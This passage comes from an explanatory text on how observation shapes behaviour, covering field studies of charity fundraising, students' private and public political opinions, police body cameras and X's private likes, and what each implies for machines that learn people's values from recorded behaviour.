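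The estimate of altruism is based on the larger gifts. Social pressure doesn't affect how much a household gives above $10, so the household gives until one more dollar brings only a dollar's worth of satisfaction. At that point *g* equals *a* − Γ, so *a* can be inferred from the size of the gift. The model also assumes that altruism follows a bell curve cut off at zero, so the number of households that care a lot about the charity can be used to estimate how many care a little.

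The cost of refusing, as rounded in the paper's abstract, was $3.80 for the children's hospital and $1.40 for a distant research center. When DellaVigna and colleagues set this cost to zero, the model fitted the data more than four times as badly, because nothing in it could then account for people checking the box.

Putting the hospital estimates back into the formula (Γ is about 10.6) shows what pressure does to different households.

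| What the household would give without pressure | What it gives at the door | What the visit is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it doesn't care about the charity | Nothing | −$3.75 |
| Nothing, but it is on the verge of giving | $6.37 | −$2.74 |
| $3 | $10 | −$0.96 |
| $6 | $10 | $1.03 |
| $20 | $20 | $12.44 |

Everyone who would freely give between about $2.30 and $10 ends up giving exactly $10, so their gifts can't be used to tell how much each person would have given freely.

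About three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but many of them would have given less. Only about half of all donors were better off for the visit. Most households that opened the door gave nothing and only felt the discomfort of refusing. A visit for the hospital lowered welfare by an average of $1.10 per household approached, including households that never came to the door. The estimated loss from a visit for the center was $0.44, which is not clearly different from zero.

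### What a naive learner would conclude from the gifts

Suppose a naive learner has only the record of gifts from unannounced visits and fits the same formula without the pressure term. It infers from a $10 gift that the donor freely chose to give $10, and calculates that the visit was worth $3.69 to that person. But the donor may have wanted to give only $3, and the visit may have left them worse off by the equivalent of 96 cents. The learner also assumes that refusing does no harm, so it values the visit at zero for people who said no. It therefore estimates that a campaign benefits some households and harms none, and a machine designed to benefit these households would send more fundraisers.

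By the published estimates, a thousand more visits for the hospital would reduce the households' welfare by about $1,100 and leave the hospital about $240 after the fundraisers were paid. The visits would also produce new gifts, which the learner would count as confirmation. If it had to pick the charity whose visits were better for the households, it would pick the wrong one. More people give to the hospital than to the hurricane center, so the learner would rate hospital visits as more welcome, but they do more harm on average because people find the hospital harder to refuse.

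The $1.10 doesn't include the benefit to the hospital's patients. If each dollar the hospital kept did more than about $4.50 worth of good, that benefit would outweigh the campaign's cost to the households. That may justify the campaign, but the learner's justification was that the households liked being asked.

A household assistant could make a less visible mistake with the same data. After seeing its owner give $10 at the door several times, it might set up a regular donation of $10. An owner who would rather give $3 would then overpay every time, even with no fundraiser present. To match the near absence of gifts by mail, DellaVigna and colleagues assumed that people get no satisfaction from giving in ways other than in person. If they are right, the owner would get no satisfaction from the automatic donation.

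A list of donations omits the evidence that would correct the learner, namely which households kept the door closed or checked the opt-out box. How a learner could separate motives in general is a larger question, but here a flyer costing a few cents did much to separate them.

The flyer also did some good. In the model, adding the check box cuts the average household's loss from a hospital fundraiser's visit from $1.10 to $0.56. The hospital nets slightly more, 29 cents per household instead of 24, partly because fundraisers skip the homes that opted out. DellaVigna and colleagues call this a possible win for both sides. The hospital's gain is uncertain, though, because the model predicts that the box raises the amount collected per household by about 9 cents, whereas the observed amount across the two charities fell by about 30 cents, a drop that was only marginally significant.

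### Other reasons to avoid a fundraiser

People might avoid the door to save time. Based on the surveys, an hour is worth about $81 in these neighborhoods, so a two-minute conversation would cost $2.70, most of the estimated $3.75 cost of refusing the hospital. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that people who like the charity but dislike the interruption would have mailed a check, and almost nobody did. This reply is weak if giving is only satisfying in person, as their model assumes. A better reply is that a conversation about the hospital presumably takes no longer than one about hurricanes, yet the estimated cost of refusing was $2.31 higher. Lost time could explain the $1.44 common to both estimates, but hardly the difference.

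Small gifts fell but large ones didn't, which suggests that the flyer did not reduce giving by making the charity look less reputable. The box may also have suggested that avoiding the fundraiser was acceptable. That explanation is harder to rule out, but it fits social pressure well enough, since only people who feel such pressure need to be told that they may avoid the fundraiser.

The estimated cost of refusing depends partly on the cluster of gifts at exactly $10, which the model treats as people giving just enough to end the pressure. But people may also give $10 because it is a single banknote. Gifts clustered at $5 too, which the model doesn't explain. When DellaVigna and colleagues estimated the model without the $10 cluster, the cost of refusing was similar but less precisely estimated.

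The dollar figures depend more on the assumed spread of altruism. The estimated cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00 when other plausible curves replaced the cut-off bell curve. The main model also gives every household the same cost of refusing. Allowing for a group that feels neither altruism nor pressure reduced the average loss from $1.10 to $0.87. The average household lost out under every variant tested, so the evidence for a loss is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

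The pressure to give at the door, whatever its size, is weak evidence of how generous people are elsewhere. In a survey of households in the area, respondents recalled giving an average of $26 to door-to-door fundraisers over the past year, $115 by mail, and $295 through channels such as employers and friends, with very large reported sums capped at $1,000. A learner with access to all of these would have data on a good deal of giving that happened without a fundraiser at the door.

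### Paying to be recognized, or to stay unnoticed

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, asked people to put a monetary value on being observed, which DellaVigna and colleagues had to infer from avoidance. In all of their experiments, on exercise and on charity, public recognition led people to do more of the desirable behavior. It also left high performers better off and low performers worse off.

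In the charity experiments, participants earned points in a task that took effort, and the points became donations. In one of several rounds, nobody else would learn their score, and in another the other participants might. Before starting, they answered 18 questions about how much they would pay to have their score revealed, or to keep it hidden, if it fell within a given range. Their answers could affect whether the score was revealed, and the rules gave them a reason to answer honestly.

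Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of these experiments. Recognition raised scores by 13% among people recruited online and by 14% among students in both a Berkeley laboratory and a Boston University classroom. The prices participants put on being seen or staying hidden differed far more between the groups. The fitted curves show the score at which people switch from paying to hide to paying to be seen.

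| Group | Average score in private | Average score with recognition | Score above which people would pay to be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 808 | 912 | about 540 |
| Berkeley laboratory | 990 | 1,124 | about 980 |
| Boston classroom | 816 | 932 | about 1,480 |

An online participant with an average score would have paid for the recognition, but a Boston student with an average score would have paid to avoid it, perhaps because classmates matter more than strangers on the internet. All three groups would look almost the same to a naive learner given only the scores, with people apparently caring somewhat more about the charity than they do in private. The learner could not detect that recognition was pleasant for one group and painful for another.

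These results also complicate the audience term, which in the microwave example was a single number for doing the act or not. Here it depends on how much a person does and on what counts as a respectable amount. If everyone's score became public and everyone worked harder, the respectable amount might rise, and a score that once made someone proud could embarrass them. An audience term estimated from a small trial may therefore be wrong when everyone's scores are public.

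Fries found two minor coding errors in the original analysis, and correcting them changed some estimates but none of the conclusions. The effect on scores also persisted under different choices about whom to include. The assumption that one curve can describe everybody in a group looks weaker. When Fries fitted a curve to each participant, individuals differed greatly in how they valued recognition. Some answers were also erratic. The original test identified 42 online participants with incoherent answers, but a test of whether each person's price moved in a consistent direction as the score rose flagged 164.

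Both methods assume that people can foresee how an audience will make them feel. A resident who reads the flyer on Friday and dreads the visit may be glad on Saturday to have given, but the doorstep estimates would count only the dread. Both methods also assume that choosing whether to face an audience does not itself affect how people feel. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) dispute the second assumption in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. In a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and in surveys about important economic decisions, they found that choices mismeasure welfare when choosing itself brings guilt, pride or anxiety, even if people are choosing which options to face later. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction did not fully capture welfare either.

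Avoiding a fundraiser for a children's hospital could well have made the Chicago households feel somewhat guilty. If so, they avoided the fundraiser less than they would have without the guilt, and $3.75 understates how much refusing bothered them.

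## Political opinions that students state in private and in public

Donors who wanted to give quite different amounts at the front door all gave $10, so no one could tell from the gifts how much each donor had wanted to give. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) looked for a similar loss of information in the opinions that students state in front of their peers.

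### Anonymous answers and shared answers

Between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses rated their agreement with political statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Ten of the 15 statements were on sensitive subjects, such as whether the government should pay reparations for slavery and whether the university should let students wear blackface for Halloween. The other five, on subjects such as school uniforms and the penny, served as a comparison because students cared less about which side their peers took. Separate surveys had asked students which answers their campus would find more acceptable. On the sensitive statements, these were always the answers closer to the average view of liberals or Democrats.

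Braghieri promised a random half of the students that nobody, including the research team, would link their answers to their identity. The other half read that about 200 students at their university would see their individual answers. They also read that they needn't type their names because the laboratory's recruitment system already had them, and at San Diego the screen then displayed each student's full name. This implied, but did not state, that their peers would know who had said what. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Braghieri explains that other students received the first-round answers without names attached, so the treatment relied on what participants believed.

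On the eight sensitive statements used in every round, the shared answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the accepted view, or roughly a fifth of a point on the 10-point scale, according to the published paper's appendix. The shift was smallest (0.11 points) for deporting people who immigrated illegally, and largest (0.33 points) for whether racial microaggressions, meaning small everyday slights, are an important problem on campus. All eight answers moved in the accepted direction, but most of the individual shifts could be due to chance, and the average shift is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the first round alone, the shift was 0.24 standard deviations. Answers to the comparison statements did not measurably change.

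Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, Orlando writes in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Bocconi University, where Braghieri works. The draft gives figures for the first round, in which Braghieri put liberal students in one group and moderates and conservatives in another.

| Answer in the first round | Anonymous | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals who agreed with reparations | 78% | 76% |
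| Moderates and conservatives who agreed with reparations | 27% | 50% |
| Liberals who disagreed with deportation | 88% | 85% |
| Moderates and conservatives who disagreed with deportation | 44% | 62% |

On reparations, the gap between the two groups fell from 51 points to 26. These figures probably overstate the typical effect. They come from only 304 students, in the round with the larger shift, and Braghieri chose these two statements because answers to them were closely tied to ideology. Across all ten sensitive statements, the gap was about 1.5 times as large in private as in public.

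Braghieri found no sign that liberals moved less only because they were already near the end of the scale. If that were the reason, the two groups should have differed most on the statements where the most liberals gave the highest possible rating, but this pattern did not appear in either the first round or the last.

Students in the first round also wrote a short answer about whether it is acceptable to stop a controversial speaker from talking on campus. About 30% of the anonymous group said it was, and the share was around 10 points higher in the group whose answers were shared. The phrase "freedom of speech" was five times as likely to appear in an anonymous answer as in a shared one. A machine learning only from the shared answers would have underestimated how much these students cared about free speech in private.

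### Adding 2 to every answer, or a different amount to each

This kind of distortion can preserve information. If every student adds 2 to their true rating, and the scale has room for it, a listener who knows this can subtract 2 to recover the true ratings. People who read letters of recommendation do something similar when they treat mild praise as a warning.

The trouble starts when students add different amounts. Suppose three students have true ratings of 3, 6 and 7.

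| Student | True rating | Public rating if everyone adds 2 | Public rating if some care more about their image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 7 | 9 | 7 |

If Ana and Ben both say 8, no correction of their answers can tell them apart. Even a listener who knows exactly how students like them behave can do no better than guess 4.5 for each, which is right on average but 1.5 points off for both. Carla supports the statement most, but in public she appears to support it least because she doesn't care what her peers think.

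Braghieri's model explains when this happens. A student likes to be thought to hold the accepted view, but dislikes saying something untrue:

payoff = *k* × *e* × (the view listeners infer) − (the cost of misstating one's view)

Here *k* is how much the student cares about their image, and *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the topic is more sensitive and when more peers will learn the answer. The cost is zero for a truthful answer and grows with the size of the misstatement. Listeners consider what sort of student would give each answer, and students choose their answers with this in mind.

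When *e* is small, everyone tells the truth. Above a threshold value of *e*, some students overstate their agreement with the accepted view, and nobody understates it. If *k* is the same for everyone, they may all overstate in the same way, in which case listeners can undo the distortion completely. But if *k* varies widely, from students who don't care at all to students who care a great deal, any overstatement loses information. An 8 may come from an honest student who doesn't mind being judged or from an anxious one whose private answer is 3. Braghieri notes that differences in concern for image also matter in a more general model by Ali and Bénabou.

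Information can also be lost when students with different views all give the same accepted answer, even if they all care equally about their image. Braghieri calls this pooling, and calls the loss that comes from differences in *k* scrambling. Scrambling caused most of the loss in the first round. The public answers looked much like the anonymous ones with noise added, so a learner that checked only for an unusual number of identical answers could easily have missed the problem.

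An audience could in principle make answers more informative. If a 7 means enthusiasm to one student and indifference to another, their honest answers are hard to compare, and the distortion caused by an audience might separate the two students' answers. The model is therefore not enough to determine whether students' public answers reveal less than their private ones.

### How much the public answers reveal

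Nobody can observe a student's true opinion directly, so Braghieri tested how well the answers predicted students' political affiliation and how much of a $100 prize they chose to share with a charity if they won it. Students made the donation decision before they learned whether their answers would be anonymous. At San Diego the charity was Athlete Ally, which campaigns for including transgender women in women's sports.

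Braghieri measured the loss with mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a listener is guessing whether a student from the first round is liberal. The listener's starting estimate is 58%, the share of those students who were liberal. The table shows how far the student's view on reparations should move that estimate, calculated from the first-round figures.

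| What the listener learns | Chance the student is liberal, anonymous answer | Chance the student is liberal, shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| The student agrees with reparations | 80% | 68% |
| The student does not agree | 29% | 40% |

The shared answer changes the estimate less in both directions. Mutual information combines these changes across all possible answers into one number. It is zero if the answers never change the estimate and highest if they always remove all uncertainty.

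Mutual information depends only on which people give which answers, so adding 2 to every answer would leave it unchanged. It therefore measures what a listener could learn if they knew exactly how the audience distorts answers, and even that listener could not recover the information lost when it falls. Orlando reports that public answers in the published study were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. The 2021 draft, based on the first round alone, reported a loss of 25 to 50%.

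In the San Diego round, Braghieri used the sensitive answers to estimate how likely each student was to be a Democrat. For a randomly chosen Democrat and non-Democrat, the estimates ranked the Democrat higher 82% of the time when based on anonymous answers and 75% when based on shared ones. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Students' views on transgender athletes distinguished donors from non-donors 83% of the time when anonymous and 73% when shared.

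These losses are large for an average shift of only a fifth of a point. An average that small can result from a minority of students shifting a lot while most don't shift at all, and listeners lose the most in that case. The records may therefore be unsafe to learn from even when an audience has a small average effect.

The shared answers might also have been less informative because worried students answered carelessly, but carelessness alone would not explain why all eight answers moved toward the accepted view. The comparison statements predicted party about equally well in both groups (57% when anonymous and 60% when shared). This also counts against carelessness, but only weakly, because accuracy so close to chance had little room to fall.

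### What other students made of the answers

In late 2023, Braghieri asked 656 other San Diego students to predict the answers from that campus. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus. At first, each student read only the anonymous group's instructions or only the shared group's, and didn't know the other group existed. They guessed what percentage of Democrats, and of everyone else, had agreed with deporting people who immigrated illegally. Orlando reports that students tended to take public statements as authentic when nothing drew their attention to social image.

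After learning about both groups, the students saw how the shared answers to each statement were distributed and guessed the average of the anonymous ones. They now made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much the audience had distorted their peers' answers.

An earlier version of this experiment, with 209 Santa Barbara students in 2020, began with two examples comparing anonymous and shared answers. After seeing these, students predicted the anonymous averages fairly accurately. On the sensitive statements, they guessed the direction of the shift correctly 74% of the time, according to Braghieri.

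They were much worse at predicting who had shifted. Only 46% said that moderates and conservatives had shifted more than liberals, and 36% said the reverse. Seventy percent believed that white students had shifted more than other students, but the experiment found no significant difference. More than 60% overestimated how many of these questions they had answered correctly.

Their error about ideology led them to read too much into public statements, treating public support for reparations as almost as revealing of a student's politics as anonymous support. Braghieri told them that 27% of moderates and conservatives had supported reparations anonymously, and asked them to guess the percentage among those whose answers would be shared. They guessed 32% on average, far below the actual 50%. Their guesses implied that a student who publicly supported reparations had a 78% chance of being liberal,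 but the true figure was about 68%.

Engineers who wanted to add a term for the audience's effect to a learner's model might ask people who know a setting how much their peers exaggerate. These students knew their campus well, yet they didn't account for the audience until someone mentioned it, and then they overcorrected. Examples corrected their estimates of the average but not their beliefs about who had changed their answers.

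### Correcting the average without recovering the person

A naive learner given only the shared answers from the first round would conclude that 65% of students supported reparations, compared with 57% in the anonymous group. This 8-point error is modest. The learner would also underestimate the gap between the two political groups by about half, which is a more serious mistake for a machine meant to serve people who disagree.

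An audience-aware learner with a single audience term for everyone would correct the first error but hardly touch the second. Sharing the answers raised the log-odds of supporting reparations by 0.36 across all students. Subtracting 0.36 from each group's log-odds gives these estimates:

| Support for reparations | Shared answers | After one correction for everyone | Anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
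| All students | 65% | 57% | 57% |
| Liberals | 76% | 69% | 78% |
| Moderates and conservatives | 50% | 41% | 27% |
| Gap between the groups | 26 points | 28 points | 51 points |

The corrected total is right, so a university could use this learner to find out what its students favor overall. But the correction makes liberals look less supportive than they are and everyone else more supportive. Separate audience terms, about −0.1 for liberals and 1.0 for the others, would recover both group averages. Applying them requires knowing each student's politics, though, which may be one of the things the learner has to infer. Students within each group presumably also differ in how much they care about their image.

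More records of watched behavior cannot solve this problem, because they never separate a person's private net value from their audience term. Even after a million watched occasions, someone with a private net value of −1 and an audience term of 2 would look identical to someone with a private net value of 1 and no audience term. The learner can distinguish them only with records of both people when nobody is watching, or with other evidence of how much each minds being seen.

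### Opinions, pledges and signatures

Even an accurate record of people's opinions is limited evidence of how they will act. At San Diego, students' anonymous views on transgender athletes predicted fairly well who would pledge part of a possible $100 prize to Athlete Ally. The average pledge was $23, but only one participant would win the prize, so pledging cost each student less than 3 cents in expectation and was more like stating an opinion again than making a sacrifice.

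Students' opinions and actions can diverge widely even without an audience. Across the three rounds, students in the anonymous group gave mandatory sexual harassment training an average rating of 8.2 out of 10. About two weeks after the first round, Braghieri emailed that round's participants an anonymous petition asking the university to require this training every year, and 26% supported it. Some students probably never opened the email, so the other 74% did not necessarily oppose the training. The rating shows that students favored the policy on average, but a learner that took it as a measure of how much effort they would make for the policy would have been badly wrong.

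The statements are also mostly about what universities and governments should do. A student can sincerely want the university to require the training and then click through it without reading. To infer how much that student privately values the training compared with an hour of free time, a learner would need to see what they do when the training is available and nobody is checking.

Students donated and signed the petition anonymously, so the experiments tested only how well opinions predict private acts. Public statements might better predict what students do in front of others, such as whether they would object to a blackface costume at a crowded party.

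## Police officers who wear body cameras

Braghieri's students changed their answers because other students would read them. Police officers with body cameras are observed by the recording device itself, which they wear on their clothing to capture what they see and hear. Supervisors or a court may watch the footage later, but the camera adds nobody to the scene. Body cameras also closely resemble the head-worn cameras that robotics companies use to film people at work.

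American police departments adopted body cameras quickly in the 2010s, after a series of killings by police. Many people hoped that officers who knew they were being recorded would use less force and receive fewer complaints.

### The Washington trial

Washington, DC, introduced its cameras as an experiment, which Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) report in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. Of 2,224 officers on patrol or station duty, 1,189 received a camera and 1,035 did not. In most of the city, the researchers paired officers who were similar in traits such as length of service and past use of force, then randomly chose one of each pair to wear a camera. The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the seven police districts over the 212 days after the first cameras reached each district.

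Officers assigned cameras uploaded an average of about 665 videos a year each. Officers not assigned cameras uploaded an average of 14, because a few obtained cameras anyway. The table gives yearly rates per 1,000 officers, with intervals calculated from the standard errors in Yokum and colleagues' appendix.

| Outcome | Officers without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
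|---|---|---|---|
| Reported uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 |
| Serious uses of force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 |
| Uses of force at night | 475 | −33 | −161 to +95 |
| Civilian complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and neither are the differences in arrests, traffic tickets or court outcomes. For all uses of force combined, the confidence interval runs from 12% fewer incidents to 30% more. The number of incidents varies so much by chance that the true change would have to be about 30% for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Yokum and colleagues are therefore optimistic, at least about use of force, when they describe their sample as large enough to detect small effects. The trial is strong evidence that cameras did not reduce force dramatically, but only weak evidence against a modest reduction.

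Because force is rare in any one encounter, the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' rates of force approximates the camera's audience term, provided both groups had about the same number of encounters. The estimate is 0.09, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.26. The audience term for the human observer in the São Paulo intensive care unit was 1.27.

### Rialto's shifts with and without cameras

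An earlier trial had suggested a much larger effect. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) worked with all 54 frontline officers in Rialto, a California city of 100,000 people. For a year from February 2012, they randomized shifts instead of officers, so the same officers wore cameras on 489 shifts and went without them on 499. On camera shifts, officers were to record every encounter, with a few exceptions, and tell people they were being recorded.

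Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. The rate without cameras was about 2.1 times as high, but with so few incidents the confidence interval runs from 0.91 to 4.78, which just includes 1, the value for no difference. Complaints fell from 24 in the previous year to 3. Two of those three came from camera shifts, so the only evidence that cameras reduced complaints is the drop from one year to the next.

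Force also fell on the shifts without cameras. In the year before the trial, the department recorded 67 incidents, or about 34 for every 499 shifts. That was twice the rate on camera-free shifts during the trial. Ariel and colleagues think that officers learned restraint on camera and kept to it when the camera was off. They also acknowledge that officers may have reported less, and that Rialto's police chief managed the experiment directly. Officers could have been responding to the chief's interest as much as to the cameras.

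A learner's estimate of the audience term depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing shifts with cameras to shifts without them gives −0.73. Comparing the camera shifts with the year before gives about −1.4, but that figure also includes the effect of anything else that changed in Rialto between the two years.

### Officers who choose when to record

Ariel then tested cameras in ten trials across eight police forces, again by randomizing shifts. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) report in *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* that the cameras had no average effect on the use of force among the 2,122 officers (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.13). But officers wearing cameras used less force in some places and more in others, and the results differed by more than chance would readily explain.

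A companion paper, *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), traces the disagreement to whether officers chose when to record. In three trials, officers followed the rules and recorded every encounter on camera shifts, and force was 37% lower than on shifts without cameras. In three others, officers on camera shifts decided for themselves when to record, and force was 71% higher. In the remaining four, officers ignored the rules on both kinds of shift, and the cameras made no difference to the use of force.

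This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. The trials did not assign discretion at random, so the police forces that enforced the rules may have differed in other ways, such as by supervising officers more closely. Two of the three strict trials had fewer than 25 officers each. The 37% and 71% figures are based on 216 and 195 incidents, respectively.

Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers turned the camera on when an encounter was already becoming violent, and that turning it on then provoked the suspect further. Selective recording couldn't have raised the count by itself, because the researchers counted every use of force that officers reported during a shift, filmed or not. But it would distort the footage. Suppose officers use force in 1 of every 100 encounters, and record all of those but only a fifth of the rest. Force then appears in almost 5% of the videos, and a learner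 that treated them as a fair sample would infer that officers are nearly five times as ready to use force as they are. An audience term can't correct this, just as it can't correct for the deleted microwave recordings.

Later evidence hasn't settled how much cameras change behavior. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review by Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), combined 30 studies. On average, cameras reduced force by 6.8%, with a confidence interval from a 19.5% reduction to a 7.9% increase. Complaints fell by 16.6% (0.7 to 30.0%), though Lum and colleagues could not tell whether officers behaved better or people just became less likely to complain. CNA (2017), a research organization, reports that a Las Vegas trial with more than 400 officers found significantly fewer complaints and reports of force among those wearing cameras. An Australian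 trial went the other way, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such programs, lists its effects on force and complaints as negative. AIR (2025), introducing a review of American reforms that includes body cameras, describes the evidence for specific policies as scant and earlier reviews' findings as mixed or narrow.

Washington's result is less of an outlier than it looks. Its interval comfortably includes the 6.8% reduction that Lum and colleagues found on average.

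### Other observers at the scene

When an officer uses force, the person subjected to it is there and can complain, and partners and bystanders with phones are often there too. The officers in Washington without cameras were therefore also being watched. In the logistic formula, *w* was 1 for both groups, and the trial measured only the effect of adding a camera to the observers already present.

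Suppose those observers lower the log-odds of using force by 1, and a camera lowers them no further. Officers with and without cameras would then use force equally often, a little over a third as often as they would if they felt unobserved. If a learner's designers took the null result as proof that the footage shows how officers act unobserved, the learner would greatly overestimate how reluctant officers are to use force when nobody can hold them to account.

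Yokum and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at nights, when fewer other cameras can see officers. They again found no effect, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, and its interval runs from 34% fewer incidents to 20% more. The test makes it less likely that street cameras were hiding a large effect, but it provides little evidence about human observers, since partners and people with phones are still around at night.

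The department was also used to scrutiny. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017), a longer working paper on the same trial, reports that the Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force there in the late 1990s and oversaw reforms until 2008. Outside monitoring may already have achieved most of what cameras could. If so, footage from Washington would show conduct already shaped by years of oversight, and cameras might have a much larger effect in a department without that history.

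### Getting used to the camera, and working beside one

Officers may have changed their behavior at first and then forgotten the camera, much as the Tanzanian doctors got used to their visitor. The working paper tracks both groups for 90 days before and after the cameras arrived and finds no significant difference in either period. It should have detected a strong effect that wore off over a month or two, but it might have missed one that lasted a few days, because 1,000 officers report only about 15 uses of force a week. If officers do stop noticing the camera, a learner could discard the early footage and treat the rest as showing how they behave without a camera, though still in front of other people.

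Officers without cameras also worked beside officers who had them. Only officers without cameras answered about a third of calls, only officers with cameras answered another third, and a mix of the two answered the rest. Officers without cameras were therefore near a colleague's camera on roughly half of their calls. If a camera restrains everyone present equally, the trial would understate its effect, but the largest true reduction that fits the confidence interval would still be only about a fifth. Reported force also didn't fall in either group when the cameras arrived, though it should have if they had changed behavior across the whole department.

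Spillover is more plausible when the same officers work shifts both with and without cameras. In the multi-site research on complaints, the cameras' effects also carried over to shifts without them, according to Oregon Knowledge Bank's summary of *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016). An audience-aware learner that used camera-free shifts as its unwatched baseline would underestimate the audience term and count part of the cameras' effect as private values.

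### Footage that nobody watches

Officers have little reason to behave differently on camera if they think nobody will watch the video. The Washington trial can't test this explanation, because it measured how many videos officers uploaded, not how often supervisors watched them. In Rialto, officers routinely viewed their own recordings, and the researchers had access to all of them. That might help explain why the cameras seemed to matter more there, but the two trials differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

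A better test would leave the cameras on and vary who reviews the footage. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* describes two six-month trials that began in early 2024. Two Arizona police departments randomly assigned a total of 90 officers to test Truleo, software that uses AI to review body-camera footage. Ninety officers are far too few to reveal a plausible change in the use of force, since the estimate was imprecise even with 1,922 officers. They might be enough to detect a change in conduct that comes up in every encounter, such as whether an officer explains the reason for a stop.

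If the null result is due to footage going unwatched, that helps a value learner, because the videos would show what officers do when they aren't thinking about later viewers. Automated review could remove this advantage. The learner would need different audience terms for footage from before and after a department adopted automated review, even if the officers and cameras stayed the same.

### Reports, averages and everyday conduct

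The counts of force come from officers' own reports, and wearing a camera may make officers more careful to file those reports. Suppose officers without cameras report 80% of their uses of force, so that the 807 on file represent about 1,009. If cameras cut the true number by 10%, to 908, but raise the share reported to 97%, the records will show 881, the same increase as in the Washington study. Yokum and colleagues say that cameras may improve reporting, but doubt that cameras have a large effect on unreported force.

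Serious force is harder to leave out of a report than minor force, so if officers reported more fully, the count of minor incidents would mostly be what rose. In the trial, serious and minor force both rose slightly, but there were too few serious cases to tell whether reporting had changed. The learner should not treat the reports as a neutral check on the footage, because what officers write also depends on who might contradict them.

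An average effect near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Surveys that Lum and colleagues review suggest that officers like cameras mainly because footage protects them against false complaints. An officer who expects the video to vindicate them may use justified force more readily, while another may hold back for fear of how it will look. The overall result and the small effects in each of the seven districts don't rule this out. If officers do differ in this way, a learner that set the audience term to zero for everyone would misjudge both kinds.

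Most body-camera footage shows no use of force. Officers with cameras in Washington each reported 0.88 uses of force and uploaded about 665 videos a year, or roughly one use of force for every 750 videos. The other videos mostly show people talking, and a learner might infer from them how officers weigh courtesy against speed, or a driver's explanation against the rule. The trial doesn't show whether wearing a camera changes any of that, because the department has no comparable record of how officers speak without one. A researcher could ride along and take notes, but the officer would still be observed.

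## Likes on X before and after they became private

The police trials added a camera to work that other people were already watching, whereas the social network X, formerly Twitter, removed most observers when it made likes private in June 2024. Until then, anyone could see which users had liked a post. Afterwards, only the post's author and the person who liked it could. If people had been liking posts largely for show, or holding back for fear of being seen, the pattern of likes should have changed.

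Ranking systems learn from this record. In 2023 Twitter reported ordering posts in users' feeds with a neural network trained continuously on likes, reposts and replies. The version that X (2026) published in May 2026 uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict how likely that user is to take each of 15 actions on a new post. It adds up the predictions, with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative weights for actions such as blocking the author. Liking a post takes only a tap, so even a slight influence from being observed could decide whether someone does it.

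### What X hid, and from whom

A few weeks before the change, X's director of engineering, Haofei Wang, explained that many people avoided liking "edgy" content because they feared retaliation from trolls or wanted to protect their public image (Michigan Public, *X now hides your 'likes' from other users*, 2024). In the logistic formula, this reluctance is a negative audience term for edgy posts, so hiding likes should increase the number those posts receive.

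X's owner, Elon Musk, soon announced a "massive increase in likes". Washington Examiner's *X moves to hide post likes to 'protect your privacy'* (2024) describes a chart he shared, which showed as many as 22,000 likes a minute in the hours after the change. The week before, the rate had rarely if ever passed 18,000. This is weak evidence because it covers only a few hours, and the surge may not have lasted. The surge could also have come from a pop-up about likes that users had just seen. According to Dawn (2024), the pop-up told them that liking more posts would improve their feeds.

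### Risky posts against safer posts, and likes against reposts

In January 2026 researchers published a longer test, using 153,704 posts that 1,045 accounts made in the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. The posts had received more than 324 million likes, or about 2,100 each on average. The researchers classed a post as risky if being seen to like it could harm someone's reputation, either because of its topic, such as politics, or because of the account that posted it, such as a partisan one.

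Because news and the seasons also affect how much people like posts, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. For example, if likes on safer posts rose by 8%, likes on risky posts would presumably also have risen by 8% without the new policy, from 2,000 to 2,160. If they actually rose to 2,200, the estimated effect is the remaining 40 likes, or about 2%. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Nobody can check this directly, but similar movements beforehand make it more believable.

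Safer posts are an imperfect comparison group. For example, Joe Biden and Donald Trump debated two weeks after the change, which would have drawn attention to political posts even if likes had stayed public. The researchers also compared likes on risky posts with reposts of risky posts, because a debate should raise both but only likes had become private.

| Likes on risky posts, compared with | Estimated effect of privacy | 95% confidence interval |
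|---|---|---|
| Likes on safer posts, first four weeks | +1.0% | −2.3% to +4.3% |
| Likes on safer posts, about four months later | −0.6% | −3.8% to +2.7% |
| Reposts of risky posts, first four weeks | −1.0% | −2.5% to +0.5% |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Compared with safer posts, likes did rise by 6% for people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, lists as extremists, and by 12.5% for left-leaning political influencers. But these accounts' likes did not rise compared with their reposts, so the accounts were probably getting more attention of every kind.

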